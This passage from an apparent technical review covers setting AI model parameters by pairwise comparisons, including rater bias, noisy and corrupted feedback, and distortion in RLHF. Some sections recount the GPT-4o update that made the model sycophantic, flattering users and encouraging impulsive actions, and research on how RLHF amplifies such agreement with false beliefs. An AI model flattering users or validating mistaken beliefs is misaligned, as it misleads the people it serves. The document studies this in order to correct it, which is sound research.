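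The thresholds ranged from 0.031 to 0.359. A participant with a threshold of 0.031 treated a missed cancer as about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and one with a threshold of 0.359 as less than twice as bad. In interviews afterwards, all ten knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing was easier than putting a number on how bad each mistake was.

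To check the results, Ali and colleagues asked each participant 15 more questions about random pairs. The estimated weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each participant's answers, and at least 87% for nine of the ten participants. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the thresholds were precise, because in many random pairs one classifier is clearly worse, and a rather different weight would predict the same answer. The study also had no baseline. Repeating the search with the same people on another day would have given a better idea of the error.

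### Choosing a prompt

An operator chooses a prompt from a list of candidates because prompts don't fall naturally along a scale, and two prompts with similar wording can produce very different results. Precision here means how close the chosen prompt ranks to the best candidate.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network takes these numbers and predicts the prompt's utility, u. After every comparison, the software retrains the network on all the answers so far, using the logistic response curve. It then picks two prompts:

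- The first is the prompt with the highest predicted utility.
- The second is the prompt with the highest value of (predicted utility) + ν × (uncertainty), where uncertainty is greater for prompts unlike the first one and unlike those in earlier pairs.

The number ν controls how exploratory the second choice is. When Lin and colleagues set it to zero, the results got worse. The results also got significantly worse when the software chose pairs at random. In the tests of pair rules for Bayesian optimization, by contrast, random pairs did almost as well.

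The experiments used simulated feedback rather than human feedback, despite the paper's title. For 30 tasks, the researchers used each prompt's accuracy as its utility and picked the winner of each comparison at random, with probabilities from the logistic formula. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, this feedback is very noisy, since a prompt with perfect accuracy would beat one with zero accuracy only 73% of the time. The method still found better prompts than its three competitors on average. On a task of naming the larger of two animals, accuracy rose from 30% at the start to 55% after 60 comparisons and 100% after 120. On a task of finding opposites, it rose from 45% to 70% after ten comparisons. When the researchers made the feedback even noisier, the method's advantage over the others disappeared.

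In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) replaced the human rater with an AI judge. Their software counts wins and losses for every pair of prompts, which gives a range of plausible win rates for each pair. It picks the first prompt by drawing one plausible win rate per pair and taking, from a shortlist of strong candidates, the prompt that beats the most rivals in that draw. It then draws again to pick the opponent, taking the prompt most likely to beat the first and ignoring any that the first has already clearly beaten. A language model periodically rewrites the leading prompt to create new candidates. The winner is the prompt that beats the most others more than half the time.

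The method was the most accurate on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, compared with four other approaches that also used no correct answers. On a task about working out who is lying, it was 94.2% accurate, compared with 86.1% for the next best approach. On a set of open-ended questions, choosing pairs this way instead of at random raised answer scores by 0.04 to 0.13 points on a 1-to-5 scale after 15 rounds.

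Wu and colleagues also ran a test that measures the precision of the choice. They took 20 prompts of known accuracy for each of three tasks and recorded the true rank of the leading prompt after each round. With a judge that always picked the more accurate prompt, the best one was in the lead by round 4. With the AI judge, the results depended on the task:

| Task | How often the judge identified the correct answer when two answers differed | True rank of the leading prompt |
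|---|---|---|
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 89% | 2 |
| Working out who is lying | 85% | About 2.5 |
| Recognizing geometric shapes | 59% | 6 to 8 |

On the shapes task, the rank did not improve over the rounds. The judge was right 59% of the time, which would eventually have been enough to find the best prompt if its mistakes had been purely random. The lack of progress suggests that some mistakes were systematic, though there may have been too few comparisons to tell. When Wu and colleagues switched to a stronger judge, which was right 87% of the time on this task, the method found better prompts.

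### Weights for merging models

An operator can combine several specialized versions of a model by averaging their parameters. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this called *Bayesian Pairwise Merging*. Each specialized version is trained to do well on one measure of quality, such as clarity or vividness. Users choose the weights in the average by comparing outputs, and these weights determine the character of the combined model.

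For each pair of outputs, A and B, the software calculates the difference in score on every measure, then divides all the differences by the largest one. If d is the resulting list, w is the list of the user's unknown weights and τ is the user's noise, then

log-odds of preferring A = (w · d) / τ.

Suppose a user gives clarity a weight of 0.7 and vividness 0.3. Output A scores 1 point higher than B on clarity and 0.5 lower on vividness, so d is (1, −0.5) and w · d is 0.55. If τ is 0.5, the log-odds are 1.1 and the user will prefer A 75% of the time.

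The software starts by assuming that all measures are equally important and updates the weights with Bayes' rule. It then merges the models using the average of the updated distribution, without further training. One weakness is that the division removes the size of the differences. A pair that is almost tied on every measure gets the same predicted log-odds as a pair with the same pattern of differences on a much larger scale, but real raters are less reliable near ties.

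Shen and colleagues tested the method on summaries of X-ray reports, image captions and short stories, with 29, 21 and 16 specialists respectively. For each task, AI models simulated six or seven users with different tastes, who gave the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows how often these simulated users preferred the personalized model to one with equal weights, excluding ties and judgments that changed with the order of the outputs.

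| Task | After 100 comparisons | After 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray summaries | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Image captions | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| Stories | 64.3% | 76.1% |

The budgets leave out ties and any comparison in which the AI rater changed its answer when the order of the options changed, so an operator would have to ask more than 100 questions to get 100 usable answers. The omitted comparisons were probably the hardest ones. One researcher also acted as a human rater, playing two characters with different tastes. Each character preferred the model fitted to its own answers.

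The personalized models did better than equal weights, but they were not the best available. After 100 comparisons, users in all three tasks preferred models fitted with the same formula but without the Bayesian version's starting assumption of equal importance. On the X-ray summaries, the Bayesian version won only 28.4% of the time. On the captions, training a separate model for each user worked even better, and the merged model won 7.9% of the time. The Bayesian weights varied less from one sample of 100 comparisons to another, partly because the starting assumption pulls them all toward equality. They could therefore be stable without being accurate.

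A simulation with known weights gives a more direct measure of precision. For each weight divided by the noise τ, the method produces a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But ranges that ignored the comparisons were about as wide and contained the true value about as often. The comparisons had hardly narrowed the possibilities, because there were so few one-bit answers and so many weights to estimate. Shen and colleagues still found improved outputs after 10 comparisons, so a personalized model can be better than the default long before anyone knows the weights precisely.

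### Steering strengths

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) let people set the steering strength of a chatbot that helps with everyday plans. For a question about where to eat dinner, a strength of −100 leads to suggestions of cheap chain restaurants and +100 to expensive ones. The researchers built three ways to set the strength:

- With a slider, the user sets the strength directly and can change it at any time.
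- With calibration, the user repeatedly picks the best of several replies written at different strengths, until the choice settles.
- With learning, the software adjusts the strength during the conversation, based on the tone of the user's messages.

Calibration is a search by comparisons. Learning from messages is closer to the directional question, since a user who complains that a restaurant is too expensive has said which way to move. In an exploratory study, 14 people tried all three methods. The results suggested that steering can match people's preferences better than prompting alone, though participants wanted different amounts of control. Bo and colleagues measured how closely the replies resembled real reviews of, for example, cheap or expensive restaurants, which shows what the replies expressed but not how far each person's chosen strength was from the one that would have suited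 them best.

Steering too strongly ruins the text, so Bo and colleagues steered only one trait at a time to avoid making the model unstable. The highest usable strength has no standard value, because the strength multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model and the method used to compute it. An operator has to find the limit separately for each vector.

The limit also restricts which comparisons are useful. Suppose the best strength is 3 and the text becomes incoherent above 4. A pair centered on 3 with a half-width of 2 compares strengths of 1 and 5. The rater will almost always choose 1, because the reply at 5 makes no sense, so the search will move below the best setting. The half-width should therefore be less than 1, which makes the comparisons harder and increases the number needed.

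*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies steering to an assistant that offers help without being asked. Users differ in when they want to hear from it, how much it should do on its own and how it should talk. The researchers first trained the assistant on conversations with 1,000 simulated people. It then adapted to each user on their own device by adjusting its steering in response to simple feedback, without retraining. In simulations, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which retrains the model.

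In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalized assistant's replies and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. These results again measure how much people liked the outputs. Such measures can improve while a setting moves away from the one that serves users best, as the GPT-4o episode in the next section shows.

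## What does systematic misreporting do to the setting reached?

A rater misreports when their answer differs from what they would prefer after a fair and careful look, whether from carelessness, habit or taste. The operator can still find the best setting if the wrong answers favor neither end of the dial, though it takes more comparisons, but if they favor one end, the operator ends up at a different setting.

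The examples use the original caution dial, with k = 8 and the best setting at 0.40, and symmetric pairs with a half-width of 0.25 unless another value is given. Here, each percentage point that misreporting adds to the upper setting's share of wins raises the balanced midpoint by about 0.01, which is also the typical random error after 2,500 comparisons.

### Random flips

Suppose a rater reverses the true answer with probability r, perhaps by pressing the wrong button. If the upper setting would have won with probability P, it now wins with probability

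(1 − r)P + r(1 − P) = 1/2 + (1 − 2r)(P − 1/2).

When P is one half, this is still one half, so the balance point stays where it was. But every departure from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2r, and the operator needs

1 / (1 − 2r)²

times as many comparisons. A flip rate of 10% multiplies the number by 1.6. A rate of 25% multiplies it by four, from 2,500 to 10,000, and a rate of 40% by 25. At 50% the answers contain no information, and above that the search moves away from the peak.

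A rate of 25% is realistic. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular collection of human comparisons, are noise. They also prove that a language model trained on N comparisons, some of them randomly flipped, can still learn to tell better replies from worse ones, provided that the good and bad examples are well separated and the flip rate is below one half by a margin that shrinks like √(log N / N).

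In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after deliberately swapping some of its labels. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy at ranking test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in score between preferred and rejected replies was more sensitive, halving at a swap rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. For closely matched replies, the factor 1 − 2r would halve the difference at a swap rate of 25%.

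Wu nearly destroyed the signal by swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, but swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Tuning is vulnerable to errors on close pairs because many of the comparisons in a search are between settings that are almost equally good. If raters get more than half of those comparisons wrong, the search moves away from the best setting, even if they are right about most pairs overall.

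Random flips can also produce a bias when a model learns from them. Swapping half the labels left Wu's smaller model with no preferences to learn, and it relied on reply length instead. Its scores correlated with length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels (by a slightly different measure).

### A habit of choosing the first or second option

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. The second replies may have come from stronger models more often, or annotators may have been more impressed by the reply they read last.

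If habit is the explanation, it adds ln(41.6/36.5) = 0.13 to the log-odds of whichever reply comes second. An operator who always showed the more cautious reply second would then settle where the lower setting's true advantage cancels this amount:

2khe = 0.13, which gives e = 0.033.

Randomizing the order of the two options removes the error. At the true balance point, the upper setting wins 53.3% of the time when it comes second and 46.7% when it comes first, which averages to 50%. This works for any response curve that treats the two options symmetrically, and here it raises the number of comparisons needed by less than 1%.

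A stronger habit requires more answers. If the order is random, a rater who half the time picks the second reply without reading either one is equivalent to a rater with a flip rate of 25%, so the operator needs four times as many answers. Human raters generally seem to do better than that. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports only a slight position bias in 40,476 comparisons. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of replies in many languages, the researchers repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the options swapped, and people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time.

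### A taste that follows the dial

Randomizing the order doesn't help when raters respond to something that changes with the dial itself. A cautious reply may sound more responsible than a bold one, for example, even when it is less useful. Suppose this adds bx to the utility that raters report. Completing the square gives

−(k/2)(x − x*)² + bx = −(k/2)(x − x* − b/k)² + constant.

The reported peak is b/k above the true one. With b = 0.4 and k = 8, the shift is 0.05, and the search settles at 0.45.

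The right-hand side is also the utility curve of an unbiased rater whose best setting is 0.45. The two raters are equally likely to give any particular answer to any comparison, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish them, whatever pairs or statistical method we choose. Collecting more comparisons therefore cannot reduce the error below 0.05.

The bias is easy to overlook. At the true peak, the upper setting wins 55% of the time when it should win 50%. With 100 comparisons, the random error in the win rate is also 5 percentage points, which hides the shift. With 10,000, the random error is 0.5 points, and the operator has a precise estimate of the wrong setting. Less noisy raters would not help either, because b and k are measured in units of the rater's noise. Halving the noise doubles both and leaves b/k unchanged.

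The shift reduces utility by b²/(2k), or 0.01 here, so a small bias does little harm to users, but doubling the bias quadruples the loss.

Few biases are exactly linear along the dial, but the same reasoning applies to other shapes. The shift is roughly the slope of the bias near the peak, divided by k, so a bias that is the same at every setting has no effect. For example, a strong taste for politeness would have little effect on where a caution dial is set if replies were about equally polite at every setting.

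### Raters who always vote the same way

Now suppose that 10% of raters choose the more cautious reply every time, whatever it says, and the rest are unbiased. The upper setting's share of wins is 0.9P + 0.1, which reaches one half when the unbiased raters choose it only 44.4% of the time. If the share of fixed voters is f, the balance point is too high by

e = −ln(1 − 2f) / (2kh).

With f = 0.1 and h = 0.25, the error is 0.056. The half-width h is in the denominator, so narrower pairs make the error larger. As the two settings become more alike, the unbiased raters' votes approach an even split, but the fixed votes stay just as one-sided.

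| Kind of misreporting | Shift at h = 0.25 | Shift at h = 0.10 | Shift at h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% random flips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit of choosing the second reply, with the cautious one always second | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.163 |
| Taste for caution, b = 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10% always choose the more cautious reply | 0.056 | 0.139 | 0.279 |

This is a problem for methods that narrow their pairs as they go, such as the Kiefer-Wolfowitz method and relative gradient descent. With 10% fixed voters and a half-width of 0.02, the balance point would be 0.70 above the peak. That is past the end of the dial, so the search would keep climbing until it reached the dial's highest setting.

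On a lopsided dial, narrower pairs reduce the bias from the shape of the curve but increase the bias from the fixed voters. With the lopsided curve described earlier (c = 24), no half-width brings the combined error below about 0.10. The half-width of 0.136 that was best for 2,500 unbiased comparisons gives an error of 0.14.

Fixed voters may be inattentive, or they may hold a firm principle. The next section covers raters who vote this way to gain influence.

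### Mistakes that repeat

Several methods in earlier sections deal with unreliable raters by asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer. This works if the errors in those answers are independent. If a badly worded reply misleads everyone in the same way, the majority answer is wrong too.

In the golden-section search described earlier, the rater was right 73% of the time, and asking each question 25 times made it more than 90% likely that all nine results would be correct. If the rater's wrong answers recur whenever the operator repeats a question, that chance is only 6%, no matter how many times the operator asks.

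Most cases are in between, with answers to the same question partly correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics says that m answers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth only

m / (1 + 0.1(m − 1))

independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply it to annotators who share working conditions. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have this correlation, they are worth about 48 independent annotators.

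The formula also shows how to spread comparisons over prompts. Suppose two answers about the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, and answers about different prompts are independent.

| How the operator collects 2,500 answers | Equivalent independent answers | Typical location error |
|---|---|---|
| All about one prompt | 10 | 0.16 |
| 25 about each of 100 prompts | 735 | 0.018 |
| One about each of 2,500 prompts | 2,500 | 0.010 |

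With a single prompt, the total can never exceed about 10, however many people answer. Adding prompts solves the problem only if the mistakes on different prompts go in different directions. If most prompts mislead raters toward caution, the average mistake also favors caution, and adding prompts won't remove it.

### A limited number of corrupted answers

A branch of bandit theory studies what happens when an adversary can corrupt some of the answers. The adversary can flip up to C of the n comparisons. If it uses every flip to favor the upper setting on the caution dial, that setting's share of wins rises by C/n, and the midpoint rises by about the same amount. With 2,500 comparisons, 25 flips move the midpoint as much as the typical random error does. If C stays fixed as n grows, this shift shrinks toward zero.

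Researchers usually measure the damage as regret, here totaled over the whole search instead of averaged. An early result for ordinary bandits, where the operator sees scores, gave a regret bound of order C√n, in which corruption multiplies the regret. Later methods reduced the bound to order √n + C, in which corruption is only added. With n = 10,000 queries and C = 50 corrupted ones, the first bound is 5,000 and the second is 150, ignoring constants.

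The same improvement is possible with comparisons. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, achieved an additive cost of order C for choosing from a fixed list of options. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, treat options described by d features, with a utility that is a weighted sum of those features. They allow the adversary to see both the pair and the true answer before deciding whether to flip it. Their method has regret of order

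d√n + dC,

apart from logarithms, and they proved that this is nearly the best possible. It fits the weights to all the answers so far, but gives less influence to answers about pairs it is very uncertain about, since one false answer there could move the estimate a long way. The operator has to supply a figure for C, or a guess.

### Misreporting that fades

People may report their preferences more accurately as they gain experience with a system. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, model this by adding an error to the gap in utility. The error in the t-th comparison can point in any direction, but its size is at most a constant times

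t^(ρ−1),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the constant is 1 and ρ is 0.75, the error can be as large as 0.32 in the hundredth comparison and 0.10 in the ten-thousandth.

One might expect fading errors to do little harm. But Cheng and colleagues proved that in the worst case, every method has regret of at least order

d × max(√n, n^ρ),

even if the operator knows ρ. With one setting and 10,000 comparisons, √n is 100, while n^ρ is 1,000 for ρ = 0.75.

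The proof uses two parabolic utility curves with a curvature of 1, one peaking a distance β above some point and the other the same distance below it. The operator can test only settings between the peaks. An error of at most β² in the reported utility is enough to make the curves look identical, so the operator can't tell which peak is real and loses utility of order β² per comparison. The error limit is smallest in the last comparison, where it is n^(ρ−1), and β² can equal this limit throughout. Over n comparisons, the loss adds up to order n^ρ.

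The bound applies to the loss during the search. An operator who cares only about the final setting can do better by keeping the pairs wide. If every error is as large as the limit allows and favors caution, the midpoint on the caution dial ends up too high by roughly

n^(ρ−1) / (2khρ).

For ρ = 0.75, the error is 0.033 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.011 after a million. It eventually disappears, but a hundred times as many comparisons reduce it only by a factor of three.

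Cheng and colleagues also give a method that matches their lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. It extends Kumagai's method by taking smaller steps when ρ is larger, so each misleading answer does less damage. An operator who doesn't know ρ has to choose how much corruption to guard against. With the usual step size, the method's regret per comparison shrinks to zero as long as the total corruption grows more slowly than n^(3/4). Smaller steps tolerate more corruption, but they slow the search even when every answer is honest.

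All these guarantees are useful only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. A constant bias violates this condition. A taste for caution with b = 0.4 adds 0.2 to every gap at a half-width of 0.25, so ρ is 1 and the bound on regret is proportional to n. The bound then no longer guarantees that the loss per comparison shrinks. The 10% of raters who always vote for caution change about 5.6% of all answers, so C is about 0.056n and the bound is again proportional to n.

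### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weights between them help determine how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and this probably amplified the shift.

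Before the release, results looked good in OpenAI's offline tests and in an A/B test, which tracked thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because users seemed to like it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

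The A/B test could not expose the bias because, like the new training signal, it recorded how users felt about replies at the time. A larger test would only have measured that reaction more precisely. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The expert testers' doubts were useful because they came from a different source.

OpenAI published no figures for the weights or for the change in behavior. Since it released several changes together, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal.

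### How training can amplify a small bias

When an operator sets a dial by comparisons, a small bias causes a small shift, because the true loss soon outweighs it. Training against a learned reward can go much further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of training that multiplies the probability of each reply by

e^(strength × reward)

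and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The strength measures how hard the training pushes toward a high reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score agreement 0.2 higher than correction. Training with a strength of 1 raises the agreement rate to 23%, and a strength of 10 raises it to 65%.

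Shapira and colleagues proved that in this idealized setting, agreement increases if and only if the exponential weight is higher, on average, for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When training is weak, the condition is that agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Agreement may therefore not increase even if raters prefer it in most pairs, provided they reject it very strongly in the others.

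They also measured how often the condition holds. For questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Because the scores came from reward models, they are only indirect evidence of what human raters prefer.

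### What researchers have measured in human raters

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. One annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and gave one 100 and the other 0.

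On a set of prompts that 100 annotators rated for harm, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so inconsistency like this doesn't average out as random error would. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If people setting a caution dial rated the same way, the inconsistent ones would make the setting more permissive as well as noisier.

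Ghafouri and colleagues did not establish that the consistent annotators were right. An annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room to vary, which could explain part of the difference. They also point out that consistency checks miss annotators who consistently apply the wrong criterion, for instance by reading "helpful" as "informative". The checks would also miss an annotator who consistently favors caution.

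Wu tested whether people notice when their recorded answer is changed. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI replies. On four of each participant's 20 trials, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply connecting the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The participant then praised the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as specific and accurate.

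The experiment suggests that operators can't rely on written reasons to catch recording errors, since people readily explain choices they never made. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators' states of mind also bias their answers. People who spend their days reading about abuse or suicide might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the answers comes from people in such a state, and the state raises their probability of making a certain choice by δ, the overall probability of that choice rises by fδ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the rise is three percentage points, which is enough to move the caution dial by 0.03. The shift is the same whether or not the annotators influence one another.

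This part is a model with illustrative numbers. The evidence that annotation work causes lasting strain comes mainly from content moderators, and no one has measured the effect on people who compare AI replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list five predictions that could test the idea. The most direct is that annotators prefer comforting replies more as they see more disturbing content, but testing it requires data that only the companies have.

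### Corrections and their limits

One approach gives less weight to answers that look biased. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) have an AI judge estimate the probability that each answer reflects a known reasoning error, such as the gambler's fallacy. The higher the probability, the less the answer counts in training the reward model.

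They tested this on questions designed to trigger such errors, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these preferences in the standard way gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when the training reduced the weight of suspect answers. The same model without any of this training scored 42.4%. The method depended on the judge. Where the judge recognized a type of bias more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. For four types that it recognized less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by one point at most. (A later section covers the judges' own biases.)

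A judge can point to the gambler's fallacy because it is a mistake in a particular answer. A taste for caution is harder to catch because it only changes how often raters choose the more cautious reply, and each choice may be reasonable. The operator could instead give less weight to every vote for the more cautious setting, but the weight has to be right. With b = 0.4 and a half-width of 0.25, a weight of 0.82 cancels the bias. A weight of 0.5 sets the dial 0.12 too low, which is more than twice as large as the original error and in the opposite direction.

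An operator who knows what attracts raters can do better by varying it separately from the dial. If raters like long replies, for example, the operator can edit the replies to equal length, or include enough long refusals and short answers to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. This works only for features that can change independently of caution. The operator must also decide whether liking long replies is a bias at all, since some users may want the detail.

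Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for sycophancy that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, the reward gap was 0.2 for every pair of agreeing and correcting replies, so the right penalty is also 0.2. They prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among all policies that don't make sycophancy worse. The penalty keeps the model from agreeing with false beliefs more than it did before training, but does not remove existing agreement. It also requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

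The operator can also measure the bias directly, using pairs whose true difference in utility is known from another source. Suppose two replies are known to be equally good but lie 0.5 apart on the caution dial. Unbiased raters would choose each half the time, while raters with b = 0.4 would choose the more cautious one 55% of the time. If k is known, the operator can estimate the shift b/k from m answers about such pairs, with a typical error of 1/(2√m). Correcting the dial to within 0.01 would take about 2,500 of these answers, as many as the search itself. The operator would also need experts, long-term outcomes or some other source to establish that the pairs are equally good.

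After the rollback, OpenAI turned to outside evidence of this kind. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

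## What if raters want different settings, or vote strategically?

When raters want different settings, an operator usually looks for the one with the highest average utility. Comparisons can fail to identify it even if every rater is honest, because a vote shows which setting a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Raters who know how the operator combines their answers may also have a reason to exaggerate.

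### Opposite groups with the same votes

Suppose two raters, Ann and Ben, judge whether an assistant should be slightly more cautious. Raising the caution setting by a small amount z changes Ann's utility by 3z and Ben's by −z, so the average rises by z and the operator should raise it. If the changes were instead z for Ann and −3z for Ben, the average would fall by z and the operator should lower it.

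If Ann and Ben never make mistakes, the operator can't distinguish these cases, because Ann always votes for more caution and Ben always votes for less. Chen and colleagues used an example with these numbers to prove that any method chooses the wrong direction at least half the time in one of the two cases, however many comparisons it makes.

Noisy answers solve the problem. If both raters follow the logistic curve and the two settings are 0.1 apart, they choose the more cautious one this often:

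| | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More caution is better on average | 57.4% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Less caution is better on average | 52.5% | 42.6% | 47.5% |

The rater with more at stake now answers more consistently, which shifts the total in the right direction. This works because the logistic curve is almost straight near a gap of zero, so the average probability depends on the average gap. Chen and colleagues proved that for any smooth response curve, the slope of the win rate at a setting is a fixed multiple of the slope of average utility.

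The proof assumes that all raters have the same response curve near zero. If Ben cares as much as Ann but answers more carelessly, his preferences count for less. The result also applies only to settings that are close together. Suppose raters are split as the prompts were in an earlier example, with 80% wanting the caution dial at 0.30 and 20% wanting it at 0.80. Average utility again peaks at 0.40, but symmetric pairs may balance elsewhere:

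| Raters | Half-width | Balanced midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy (k = 8) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Noisy (k = 8) | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Sharper (k = 24) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Error-free | Any | 0.30 |

When raters want different settings, making them more reliable makes the result worse. A rater can't choose an option more than 100% of the time, so once the minority almost always votes for more caution, caring even more adds no votes. If raters make no errors, the majority gets exactly the setting it wants, however strongly the minority prefers more caution.

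### Distortion

The loss can be much larger when the options are whole replies instead of points on a dial. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by dividing the highest achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves. A method's distortion is the worst case of this ratio. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

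In their model, each user's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1, and the log-odds that the user picks one reply over another are β times the difference in utility. With β = 5, a user picks the better reply 99.3% of the time when the difference is 1, the largest possible.

Suppose about 2.5% of users value reply A at 1 and all other replies at 0. The remaining 97.5% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. The minority nearly always votes for A, while the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every reply wins half its comparisons against every other. Reply A has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.010, but if each user answers only one question, nothing in the answers distinguishes A. With many replies to choose from, a method will almost certainly pick one of the others. Gölz and colleagues use this construction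 to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for larger values.

Standard training methods can do worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward score per reply to everyone's pooled comparisons, as if they came from a single person. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a free choice of scores, RLHF ranks replies by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. This rule favors replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others dislike. In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion.

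Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward scores. It looks for a mix of replies that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted mix, including the one with the highest average utility.

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
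| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most proportional to β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The last column matters because developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Exponential distortion can arise with β = 10 and just three replies, A, B and C. Suppose one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Against C, B wins 0.025% of its comparisons and A wins 0.022%. If C appears in comparisons about 22,000 times as often as A or B, these small win rates determine the scores, and B gets a higher reward than A.

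Suppose the starting model almost never writes C, the best choice, and the limit on training prevents much change. That leaves A and B, and training favors B, even though its average utility is 0.0002, 500 times lower than A's 0.1.

This example depends on a large mismatch between the replies that users compared and those the starting model writes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores can reproduce all the observed preferences, fitting finds the closest match and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared replies come from the starting model itself.

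Nash learning's guarantee covers only average utility across the whole population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, so one group of users may do much worse.

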